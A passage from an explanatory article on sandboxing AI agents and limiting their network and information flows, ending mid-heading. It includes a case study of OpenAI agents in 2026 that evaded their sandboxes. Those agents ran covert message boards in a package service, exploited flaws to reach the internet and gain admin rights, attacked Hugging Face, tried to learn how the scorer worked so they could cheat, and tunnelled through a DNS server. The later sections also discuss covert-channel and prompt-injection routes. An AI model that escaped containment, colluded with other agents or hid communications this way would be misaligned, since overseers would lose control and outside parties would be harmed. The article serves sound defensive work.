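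Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains how OpenAI built one. Every Windows process carries a token that identifies its user. Codex creates an extra identity for the sandbox and gives it permission to write in the project folder. It then starts commands with a token that makes Windows check each write twice, once for the user's permission and once for permission held by at least one identity on a short list that includes the sandbox's own. In the startup-file example, the user would have permission, but normally no identity on the list would, so Windows would block the write.

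Blocking the network was harder. OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights, so its first version changed the settings that common network programs read, which would make Git and package installers fail. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection itself. Malicious code could do this deliberately, and some harmless programs would do it because they had their own network code. The restriction was narrow, since it blocked only the routes its developers had thought of.

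Windows Firewall could block all outbound traffic, but its rules couldn't single out the sandboxed commands. A rule for the user would have disconnected everything the user ran, and a rule for Python would have disconnected every Python program. OpenAI therefore had Codex create two extra Windows users and block all such traffic for one of them. Commands that shouldn't have network access now run as the blocked user.

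This version needs administrator rights during setup. The first version remains as a fallback but isolates the network less strongly, so a Windows user who has turned the network off should check which version is running.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends a similar approach in NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Based on its experience, it calls three controls mandatory against prompt injection:

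- Block network access except to known, trusted destinations.
- Block writes outside the project folder.
- Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce restrictions on agents because a check on a tool call happens too early. Once a command starts another process, the agent's program can no longer see or control what that process does. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to run a restricted one.

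Codex's defaults come close to the first two controls but are narrower than the third. NVIDIA wants every file that configures an agent, including the instruction files the agent reads when it starts, to be changed only by the user, by hand, and not by the agent after an approval prompt. Codex makes the project folder writable and protects a few named folders inside it, which amounts to a denylist.

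The red team also recommends, but doesn't require, blocking reads outside the project folder. It advises asking a person about every exception each time it comes up, because an action that was safe once may not be safe on the next call. For a whole organisation, it suggests these tiers:

1. A company-wide denylist covers critical files, and neither users nor their approvals can override it.
2. The agent can read and write freely in the project folder, except for configuration files.
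3. An allowlist permits particular operations the agent needs, such as reading one key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless a person approves that case.

With these limits in place, NVIDIA considers command lists redundant, though they may help if somebody misconfigures the sandbox.

None of this does much to prevent accidents inside the project folder, where the agent can delete or overwrite almost anything. In the story of the 48,218 deleted files, a sandbox would have helped only if those files were outside the folder the agent could write to. For files inside it, the best protection is probably a backup the agent can't reach.

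### Containers and virtual machines

An operator can also run the commands in a separate environment. A container uses namespaces like those described above to give a program its own files and tools, but it shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel.

| | Codex's local sandbox | Container on Linux | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host's | The host's | Its own |
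| Files it can see | Most of the user's disk | Its own files and any shared folders | Its own files and any shared folders |
| User's installed tools | Available | Someone has to install them again | Someone has to install them again |

Whether an agent shares the host's kernel matters most when the agent can exploit software flaws. A flaw in a shared kernel may give a process in a container control of the host. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives control only of the simulated computer, and the agent needs a second flaw to reach the host. NVIDIA recommends virtualization for this reason but doesn't include it among the three mandatory controls. Docker's *Network policies* describes a small virtual machine as the main barrier around the company's sandboxes, and Cloudflare's *Sandbox* describes one for each agent.

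OpenAI chose neither for Codex on a user's own computer. Developers customise their laptops heavily, and reproducing that set-up in a container takes work. Some jobs also need tools that run on the host. Wiesen rejected Microsoft's disposable virtual machine partly because Codex has to work on the user's actual files, and partly because Windows Home doesn't include it. He also rejected AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's are not. Surapani and colleagues found the same problem with least privilege.

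Those objections concern convenience more than safety, and a developer who can accept a separate environment gets a stronger barrier. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a design in which the agent stays on the user's Mac but its commands run in a Linux virtual machine. The virtual machine can reach only the folders the user shares and has no network access by default. Willison keeps the agent outside the virtual machine so that it can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings.

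Keeping the agent outside the sandbox also removes one network exception, because the machine that runs the commands doesn't have to contact the model. An agent inside the sandbox needs that connection, and Docker warns that a policy allowing only package sites would cut it. Willison's three versions are prototypes, though, so they have had much less use than the sandboxes built into the main products.

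Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a container that blocks the system calls it needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. A malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's login, so OpenAI limits this advice to trusted projects.

### Secrets the agent can still read

Blocking the network stops a command from uploading a key, but the command can still print it. The output goes back to the model, which runs in the cloud. The agent could then include the key in a call to a connected app, which the sandbox doesn't control.

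Codex users can reduce this risk by denying access to particular files or file name patterns. On Linux and Windows, Codex may search for matching files before it starts the sandbox, down to a depth the user sets. Matching files below that depth may stay readable. An allowlist is safer because it denies access to the whole disk except the project and the few system folders that common tools need.

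Keeping the secret out of the agent's environment is better still. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a setup script installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. For keys the agent needs during the task, Willison uses a *proxy*, a program that passes on network requests. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key outside the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes the same method.

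OpenAI recommends this for outside services, but notes that one key remains readable in its own hosted design because the environment needs it to connect to OpenAI. That key can't do anything else, so an attacker would gain very little by stealing it.

If the proxy adds the key to each request, the agent can't copy the key but can still use it. If the key allows the agent to delete customer records, an injected instruction can still make it delete them while it is running. The principle of least privilege therefore applies to the proxy's key too.

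### Files that other software runs later

A coding agent has to write files, and other programs eventually run many of them. OpenAI gives the example of a code formatter installed in the project folder. The agent could add malicious code to it without leaving the sandbox. If the user's editor runs the formatter on every save, the next save runs that code with the user's full permissions.

The user may not notice the change, because Git often ignores the folder that holds installed packages and might not list the altered formatter as modified. OpenAI also warns about build steps, scripts that run during installation, and shared folders.

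An agent can write code to a file that the user's editor later runs with all of the user's permissions. A virtual machine doesn't prevent this if it shares the project folder with the host, because the editor on the host opens the same files. A record of the sandbox's network traffic won't show the harm, since the code may run days after the agent has finished.

NVIDIA recommends running the whole editor, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. This is less convenient, but it closes the route as long as nobody opens the project outside the sandbox. A less disruptive measure is to make the folder of installed packages read-only, which means the agent can't install new ones. The user could also delete that folder after each session and reinstall the packages from a trusted source, but somebody would still have to review the project's own code for malicious changes.

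### Network rules from narrow to broad

A closed network prevents many useful tasks, so operators often make exceptions. The usual choices, from narrowest to broadest, are:

| Rule | What commands can contact | How data could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside the sandbox | Through shared files, or tools that run elsewhere |
| Domain allowlist | Any page on the listed sites | In uploads to those sites, or through services behind them |
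| Inspecting proxy | Sites where the proxy permits some kinds of request | Hidden in a permitted request |
| Open access | Any public address | In almost any request |

A domain allowlist is simple to write but covers whole sites. Docker warns that allowing GitHub's domain gives an agent access to everything on it, including pages that strangers wrote, and that the agent could use the site to send data out. OpenAI says that its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed site is trustworthy.

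Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can identify the site a command contacts but can't read the request. An inspecting proxy decrypts the request, checks it, and encrypts it again, so it could allow downloads from a code-hosting site but refuse uploads. This makes it reasonable to allow a site that would be too risky to allow by name alone. However, the proxy can't reliably recognise client details if the agent has reworded or encoded them.

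Some proxies decrypt traffic without using this ability to restrict requests. Docker's proxy decrypts requests by default and can add login details to them, but its rules cover only domains and addresses. For programs that don't accept the proxy's certificate, Docker offers a bypass that passes their traffic through encrypted.

Operators should check a network policy's default as well as its list of exceptions. Codex starts with no network access, while Docker's standard policy permits the whole public internet and blocks only private networks and the host computer. Docker's terms are also unusual, because its "allowlist mode" permits everything except what the user blocks, and its "denylist mode" blocks everything except what the user permits.

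Codex can be misconfigured in a different way, because network access and its filtering proxy are separate settings. Turning on access alone lets commands reach the whole internet. If the proxy is also on but no sites are listed, commands can't reach any outside site.

Site names are another weak point, because a computer has to look up a name's numerical address before it connects. The lookup itself can carry data, so NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. An attacker who controls a name can also switch its address from a public website to a machine on the company's private network. Codex checks the address before it allows a connection, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk. Where such an attack is plausible, OpenAI recommends a second limit at a lower layer of the network.

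### What an allowed service can reach

An allowlist entry gives the agent access to a service, and the service may have access to much more. This indirect access is the agent's *transitive reach*. In the email example, the company closed all outbound traffic except to its calendar server. But many calendar servers can email invitations to anyone:

```
agent → network gateway → calendar server → outsider
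```

The assistant could put client details in a calendar event and invite an outsider. The gateway would let this through because it permits traffic to the calendar server. Such a leak requires no software fault and could happen by accident if the assistant invited the wrong client.

A flaw in an allowed service can extend the agent's reach further. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an agent that takes over a destination on its allowlist can reach whatever that destination can, as happened in July 2026 when an OpenAI agent escaped through an allowlisted package service. GitLab says operators usually ask what data could leave through an allowlist entry. They also need to ask what the service can contact and what an agent in control of it could do.

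The company could provide software packages through a read-only mirror, a local copy that the agent can download from but not change. A separate job that the agent can't influence adds approved packages. This is safer than a service that fetches missing packages on request, because the agent can send a little information out even in the name of a package it requests. But the agent has to wait when it needs a package nobody has added.

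A mirror still runs software that may have flaws. GitLab recommends blocking the functions that a downloading program never needs, such as administration, configuration and the renewal of access tokens. This also helps protect against undiscovered flaws in those functions.

Separate credentials limit what the agent can do through a service that works correctly. The company could give the assistant a calendar login that lets it create events but not invite anyone outside the company. An agent that takes over a service may also be able to use the credentials stored there, so a package mirror, for example, shouldn't hold a password for the customer database.

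The strongest measure is to block the service from making onward connections. A firewall outside the service can enforce this even if the agent takes full control of the service, whereas a read-only login works only if the service checks it correctly. GitLab recommends limiting a package service's connections to the public registries it draws from. This reduces the risk but leaves some, because outsiders can publish on some registries. A mirror that receives its packages from a separate job may not need any outbound connections.

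The calendar server can't be cut off so completely if staff use it to invite clients. The company could run a second server for the assistant, with no outside mail, and copy approved events across. For a small company that may be too much work, and the restricted login is probably the better choice.

GitLab also recommends monitoring. A package service normally handles short connections and small downloads, and most requests succeed. Long connections, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, or any attempt to use an administrative function could therefore trigger an alert. Finally, GitLab recommends treating any service an untrusted agent can reach as if it were on the public internet. For the email company, that would mean updating the calendar server as promptly as its public website, even though only staff and the assistant can connect to it.

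## A narrow repair that failed at OpenAI in 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the internet through a package service that OpenAI had repaired a few days earlier. The repair closed the routes that OpenAI's staff had found but left the service in place, and within two days agents were using it to reach the internet again. Two weeks after the repair, OpenAI cut the service off altogether. OpenAI describes both steps in its August technical report, so the case can serve as a rough, unplanned test of a narrow restriction.

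### Notes in a shared service

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. Each run has its own container, usually with a shell and a way to install software. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a controlled service called WebCache. According to a shorter account from OpenAI, sandboxes could also contact Artifactory, a software package service that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI meant most of its agents to be isolated from one another, but many runs shared a single Artifactory login that let agents store files as well as download them.

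The first file an agent is known to have stored in Artifactory dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database missing from its environment. It reasoned that another agent might have it and stored a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, agents that came across such notes began adding their own. The login OpenAI had given them allowed this, so they didn't have to break into anything.

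By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, with some help from the notes. On the same day, other agents got out through WebCache and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site, using publicly exposed access tokens. OpenAI has no evidence that this relay played a part in the July attack, but agents had found two ways out by the end of May, and only one was through Artifactory.

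Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the notes, as well as some cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory during ExploitGym, the security test with the 198 unsolved tasks. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both episodes among the missed warnings.

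### The repair of July 5 and 6

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Staff restoring it found an administrator-level break-in, with user accounts and plug-ins that no employee had created. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a new copy online early on July 6. The new copy was empty, so the old messages were gone.

OpenAI also stopped giving the shared login to new runs, blocked the paths in Artifactory that had the known flaw, and limited the types of request agents could send. These restrictions were narrow. Agents could still contact Artifactory, which could still store some of what they sent and connect to the internet. The repair seemed to work at first, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed on July 6. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7.

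| What agents regained | When (UTC) | Time since the new copy went online |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | July 8, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| A message board | July 8, 16:01 | 63 hours |
| Administrator access | July 13, 08:46 | Just over 7 days |

The first two delays make the repair look better than it was, because the tests were paused for much of that time. Greenblatt and his two co-investigators examined records of the runs for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The first runs in those records began at about 21:00 on July 7, only three hours before an agent reached the internet, although other runs may have started earlier. In May, agents had taken 18 days to get from the first recorded attempt to a success.

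The new message board used the same service, but agents now put messages in folder names instead of writing notes in files. Taking away the shared login didn't prevent this, because some routes to the message board didn't need it. One agent observed that it could browse Artifactory without logging in, and creating a folder required only the minimal permissions that agents needed to install packages.

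Agents gained internet access by exploiting a separate flaw that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's developer, JFrog, had known about, and blocking the old paths could not have closed it.

The repair worked best against administrator access, which OpenAI's staff were trying to prevent. Further attempts to gain it on July 9 failed, and agents succeeded only after finding another unknown flaw. So the repair probably delayed administrator access by several days. The people in charge of the response didn't realise at the time that a message board existed or why it mattered, so they had no reason to look for other ways agents could run one.

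The best evidence in this case for closing whole classes of action comes from July 9. Two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and the second then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection, even though the sandbox had already failed. In this instance the ban on direct traffic worked, but the agent got out through Artifactory, which the rules allowed it to contact as an exception.

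### How one discovery spread

An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main message board. Greenblatt dates its first real message to about 23:00 on July 8. OpenAI gives an earlier time, 16:01, which is probably the time of the first folder, since the agent spent about seven hours testing what it could do with folders before writing to anyone. Within three hours of the first real message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

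The founder of the main board didn't know that other agents had started one in a different part of Artifactory about five hours earlier. Agents also left messages in a second storage area and in the labels attached to stored items. If OpenAI had blocked only messages in folder names, agents would very likely have moved to one of these other places.

Agents shared what they found on the board, so each discovery had to be made only once. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them there. Agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. In the earlier calculations, an agent's chance of success depended on the routes it could find by itself, but here an agent that had found nothing could use what another had posted.

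OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which also made it likely that at least one would find a new way to leave messages. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, the chance that at least one agent would succeed is 1 − 0.9999^20,000 = 0.86. One is enough if the others can read what it writes. A restriction that fails once in 10,000 runs would probably show no failures in a test of a few hundred.

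For the same reason, we can't estimate the substitution share *s* from this case. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents hit a blocked path and gave up. The METR investigators mostly saw transcripts from a search for agents that had used the main board, so their data largely leaves out the agents that gave up.

### Conditions that made failure more likely

OpenAI didn't run a control group of the same agents with the old Artifactory or with no package service, so nobody can say how much the repair reduced the agents' activity. The tests after the repair may also have involved far more agents than the runs in May.

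The agents were also unusual, because most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the routes to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced it and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Emptying Artifactory on July 6 erased the notes but couldn't undo that training. A model that had never used such a board might have taken much longer to build one, or might not have tried.

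GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol can't be cleanly compared with the research model, because Sol's agents could use the board and the exploits that the research model had already produced. OpenAI also found that several models improvised ways to communicate during training, but it doesn't say whether Sol was one of them.

OpenAI ran the models without the production safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It later ran the automatic reviewer from Codex on some of the records and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The missing safeguards, impossible tasks and long reasoning times make the July failure a better guide to training runs and tests of dangerous abilities than to a customer's coding agent.

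### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR published its account on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The formal scope went back to June 26, but almost all the data Greenblatt and his colleagues saw was from July 7 or later. Their account is therefore independent evidence about the new message board and the attack, but not about the notes in May, the quality of the repair or the closure on July 20.

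The investigators hadn't read OpenAI's report before it came out, as Greenblatt notes in his summary, so the two accounts lend each other some support where they agree. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they mark in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls the terms "extremely restrictive" and wants the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

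A more practical weakness is that the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They concede they can't rule out misleading analysis.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. The METR investigators think most wanted to know how the scoring program worked. The agents already had a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they got by cheating. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

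These shares are rough because an AI agent assigned the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. Most of the 100 agents showed some interest in both, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

The agents' motive still affects which narrow restrictions could have worked. If they were looking for solutions, OpenAI could have used tasks with no published answers, but if METR is right, most of them would still have had a reason to continue. OpenAI could also have told the agents how the scorer worked, but the scorer never checked the transcripts, so they would have learned that their cheat would succeed. Cutting off Artifactory's outbound connections would have blocked the attack under either motive.

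### The closure from July 20

Agents were still inside Artifactory a week after Hugging Face shut them out. On July 19 they broke out of an Artifactory container into OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test, a different model found secret signing material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to make itself an administrator. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face.

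Some of the first measures were again narrow. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that agents had used for messages. Somebody had to identify each repository, and missing one could have kept the board running. OpenAI then blocked access from the research sandboxes to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment, so identifying individual repositories was no longer necessary.

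| | Repair of July 5 and 6 | Closure from July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | New copy with some paths and requests blocked | Blocked, then removed |
| Outbound traffic from sandboxes | Direct access blocked, Artifactory allowed | All denied at first |
| ExploitGym | Resumed on July 7 | Blocked from running |
| Main model involved | Still in use | Shut down by July 25 |

OpenAI also required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine and cut the private links to WebCache. It stopped the test and shut down the main model in the same week, so this case doesn't clearly show whether closing a whole class of actions works either. If no agent escaped in the following weeks, that may have been because the agents most likely to try were no longer running. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by July 23, then found another version still in use and shut it down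 on July 29.

The closure also removed a service that many agents needed to install software. OpenAI says it is bringing models back one workload at a time, with restrictions on each.

In the long term, OpenAI plans a broader rule for high-risk workloads. They must not be able to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. Their code must run in virtual machines, with separate network limits for the sandbox and for the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that the sandboxes can still contact, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

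Two layers help only if they don't share an exception. If each failed independently in 1% of attacks, both would fail in 0.01%. But if both had allowed traffic to Artifactory in July, the agents would have passed through both. The plan keeps one exception, a service that supplies stored web pages. Some lower-risk workloads may also use it to fetch live pages after a case-by-case review. WebCache did a similar job in May, when agents used it to send data out as well as read. What the new service will accept and where it can send it are therefore probably the most important things to check in the design.

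OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning too. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is claiming this in hindsight, and in June an alert reached staff, who let the test continue. To address this, responders must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

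### The September incident

On September 20, another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the incident, based on a report by OpenAI. The agent had to use a set of clues to find information about the author of a blog post, and it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web.

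1. The search tool returned unrelated results.
2. The agent wrote code to query other search engines, and the requests failed.
3. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, found the test's data in the stored copy and searched it for the answer.
4. When that was inconclusive, it tried to contact a public chatbot, and a proxy blocked the request.
5. It discovered that the environment's own DNS server, which looks up the addresses of websites, could reach the public internet. It used this server to pass questions to a chatbot.

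The agent first sent a test question about the capital of France. When it got the right answer, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach the rest of the web. A single agent made this substitution in a single run, without a message board.

Like Artifactory, the DNS server was a weakness because the agent could contact it and it could contact the outside world. NVIDIA's advice to allow lookups only through trusted servers would probably not have been enough, because this server belonged to the environment. Security depended on which names the server would look up. OpenAI has since restricted lookups to a limited list and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped this agent.

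The training already penalised this behaviour, and OpenAI says the penalty worked correctly, but the agent did it anyway. A penalty can make a behaviour less frequent over many runs, but it doesn't block it in any single run. Monitoring flagged the agent, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Somebody stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, compared with the 30 minutes in the August plan.

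OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This is about as broad as a class closure can be. A model without tools can still produce text, but it can't send a request to a DNS server or a package service, so OpenAI didn't need a complete list of such services before it acted. The pause also kept these models from doing any work as agents, so it was practical only as a temporary measure.

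The pause had no fixed end date. OpenAI said it would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further attack tests. It was still in force on September 27, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). A separate statement, quoted in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), gives a looser condition, that OpenAI must be confident it has additional safeguards. According to that statement, the company also expects to have to "hit pause" again.

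Condon reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Those agents presumably had permission to use the web, so repairing the DNS gap would not stop them, and OpenAI would need a rule on what an agent may publish.

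### Whether the sandbox was just badly built

A sceptic could say that we can learn very little about narrow restrictions from these incidents, because OpenAI built and monitored its environment badly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Many supposedly isolated agents shared one login to a service that, as far as the METR investigators could tell, JFrog hadn't designed to keep users apart. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June but didn't stop it. On July 19, agents took over a machine through a flaw that was already public.

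This explains the message board well. The board involved only storage that many agents could write to and read from, not an unknown flaw. A careful designer would have given each run its own storage or made the service read-only. This also explains why the July repair targeted the wrong effect, since the people responsible hadn't understood what earlier responders had seen.

It explains the internet access less well. The agents used flaws that JFrog didn't know about, so even a competent operator couldn't have patched them in advance. An operator could have assumed such flaws existed and blocked Artifactory's own connections to the internet, but that would have closed a whole class of action. On this point, then, the sceptic's remedy is the one the case seems to support.

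If poor construction was the whole problem, a better-built environment with a few well-chosen exceptions should be secure. The September incident is some evidence against this, because it happened two months after the closure, when OpenAI had good reason to be careful, and again involved a supporting service that could reach the outside. The evidence isn't decisive, since OpenAI was still introducing its new design and may not yet have applied it to that environment.

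## Limiting where information can flow

OpenAI's agents left messages in folder names, and one of them later questioned a chatbot through a server that looks up web addresses. Nobody designed either service to carry messages, but two parties can communicate whenever one can change something and the other can observe the change. This makes a class of information channels harder to close than a class of actions. An agent has to make one of a few system calls to delete a file, whichever command it uses, but it can reveal the file's contents through anything it shares with the recipient.

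If the recipient can tell apart *n* states of a shared resource, each change to it carries up to log₂ *n* bits. Suppose the email company gives its assistant a calendar login that can create events but can't invite outsiders, and the company's website shows clients when staff are busy. With 32 possible start times and 8 possible lengths, an event can take 32 × 8 = 256 forms, so it can carry 8 bits, enough for one letter of text. The assistant doesn't have to write anything in the event, so a check of the event's text would find nothing.

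### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes the general problem of a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson notes that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas wrong results at least give the customer evidence of bad work. A year without a known leak is therefore only weak evidence that the email company has had none.

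He sorts the possible channels into three kinds:

| Kind | What it is | Lampson's example | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Something the program can write and an outsider can read | A temporary file | A note in a shared folder |
| Legitimate | Output the program is supposed to produce | The bill for its services | A reply to a client |
| Covert | Something not intended to carry information | Its effect on the computer's speed | How long it takes to reply |

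Later writers classify these channels differently. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* counts some storage channels as covert, such as a system-wide table that one program fills and another finds full. Lampson's list includes file locks, which stop one program from writing to a file while another reads it. Even when the lock works correctly, a program can open and close a file to signal one bit at a time to anyone who tests whether the file is free. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels in general as side effects of trusted software that functions properly, so an operator can't count on a bug fix to remove them.

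Lampson requires a confined program to keep nothing between calls, which already rules out an agent that saves notes for its next session. He then proposes four rules:

- **Total isolation.** The program may not call any other program. He considers this impractical, because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak.
- **Transitivity.** If the program calls another one that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that one too.
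- **Masking.** The customer decides everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, this means working out the amount in advance, as with a purchase order.
- **Enforcement.** The operating system makes the program's covert signals match the customer's specification, for instance by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity.

Under the transitivity rule, OpenAI would have had to either trust its package service completely or confine it as tightly as the sandboxes. Masking could also fix the calendar problem. If a person picks the time and length of every event, the assistant can choose only whether to propose one.

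This scheme's weakness is that somebody has to list every channel before blocking it. Lampson doubts that anyone can do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity, and he offers his own list only as the examples he could think of. Someone trying to block information channels therefore faces a similar problem to someone writing a denylist.

Steven Lipner replied in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. To remove timing signals, for example, the system would have to show each program a clock that depends only on that program's own activity, and users could still read the time from a clock on the wall.

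### Slowing a channel that stays open

Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The US Defense Department took this approach in its 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for rating secure computers. The standard classed a covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit every 10 seconds.

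These limits protect large files much better than small secrets:

| What leaks | Size | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-character password | 64 bits | Under 1 second | 64 seconds | 11 minutes |
| A 100-kilobyte client list | 800,000 bits | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| A 1-gigabyte file | 8 billion bits | 2.5 years | 254 years | 2,535 years |

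No practical rate limit protects the password, so the company has to prevent the agent from accessing it. A rate limit on other data has to cover all the agents together, because 1,000 agents that each had a channel of 1 bit per second could send the client list in about 13 minutes.

A channel of 1 bit per second carries about 11 kilobytes a day, and one ordinary web request can carry more than that. A company whose assistant has open web access therefore gains almost nothing by hiding how long the assistant takes to reply. Covert channels like reply timing matter once the easier routes are closed, and mainly when an agent sends a signal on purpose, because client details are far more likely to leak by accident in the text of an email than in its timing.

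### Breaking up dangerous combinations

Closing every channel is rarely practical, so some rules restrict combinations of tools instead. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker hijacks the agent through the untrusted content and makes it send out the private data. An operator can prevent this by removing whichever of the three the job needs least.

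A single tool can combine all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public reports filed by strangers, read private code, and publish that code in proposed changes.

Outside communication is the hardest ingredient to remove with confidence. Willison calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless", such as by loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Data can also leave through a second agent. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison relays a demonstration by PromptArmor against Google's coding tool Antigravity. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code, then send them out through a sub-agent that controlled a browser. An operator who had reviewed only the main agent's tools might have missed this route.

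Suppliers usually respond to such attacks by closing the particular route the attacker used. Willison points out that this doesn't help people who combine tools from several suppliers, because no single supplier sees the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties:

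- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. The trifecta concerns only data theft, but Meta's property C also covers changes such as deleting records, which can do harm without any message leaving the company.

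The email company could meet the rule in three ways, each with a route left over:

| Properties kept | What the company gives up | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reading mail from strangers | A trusted client forwards a message with an injected line |
| A and C | Access to the mailbox and client list | The assistant sends spam, or reveals what the user typed into the request |
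| A and B | Sending without approval | A tired employee approves a bad draft |

Meta acknowledges the problem of blind approval and says the rule doesn't address ordinary mistakes. The original accident, in which a half-finished quote went to the wrong client, required no untrusted input, so an assistant with properties B and C could repeat it.

Meta lets an agent change its configuration during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. Any injected text is still in the conversation, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that got its network access back would have all three properties at once, namely exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and the ability to communicate outside.

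Starting a new session clears the conversation but may leave saved files in place. An agent might read the web and save a note, which a later session with access to private data then reads. The operator has to treat that note as untrusted input. Otherwise, the two sessions can together complete the attack, even though each appears to follow the rule.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

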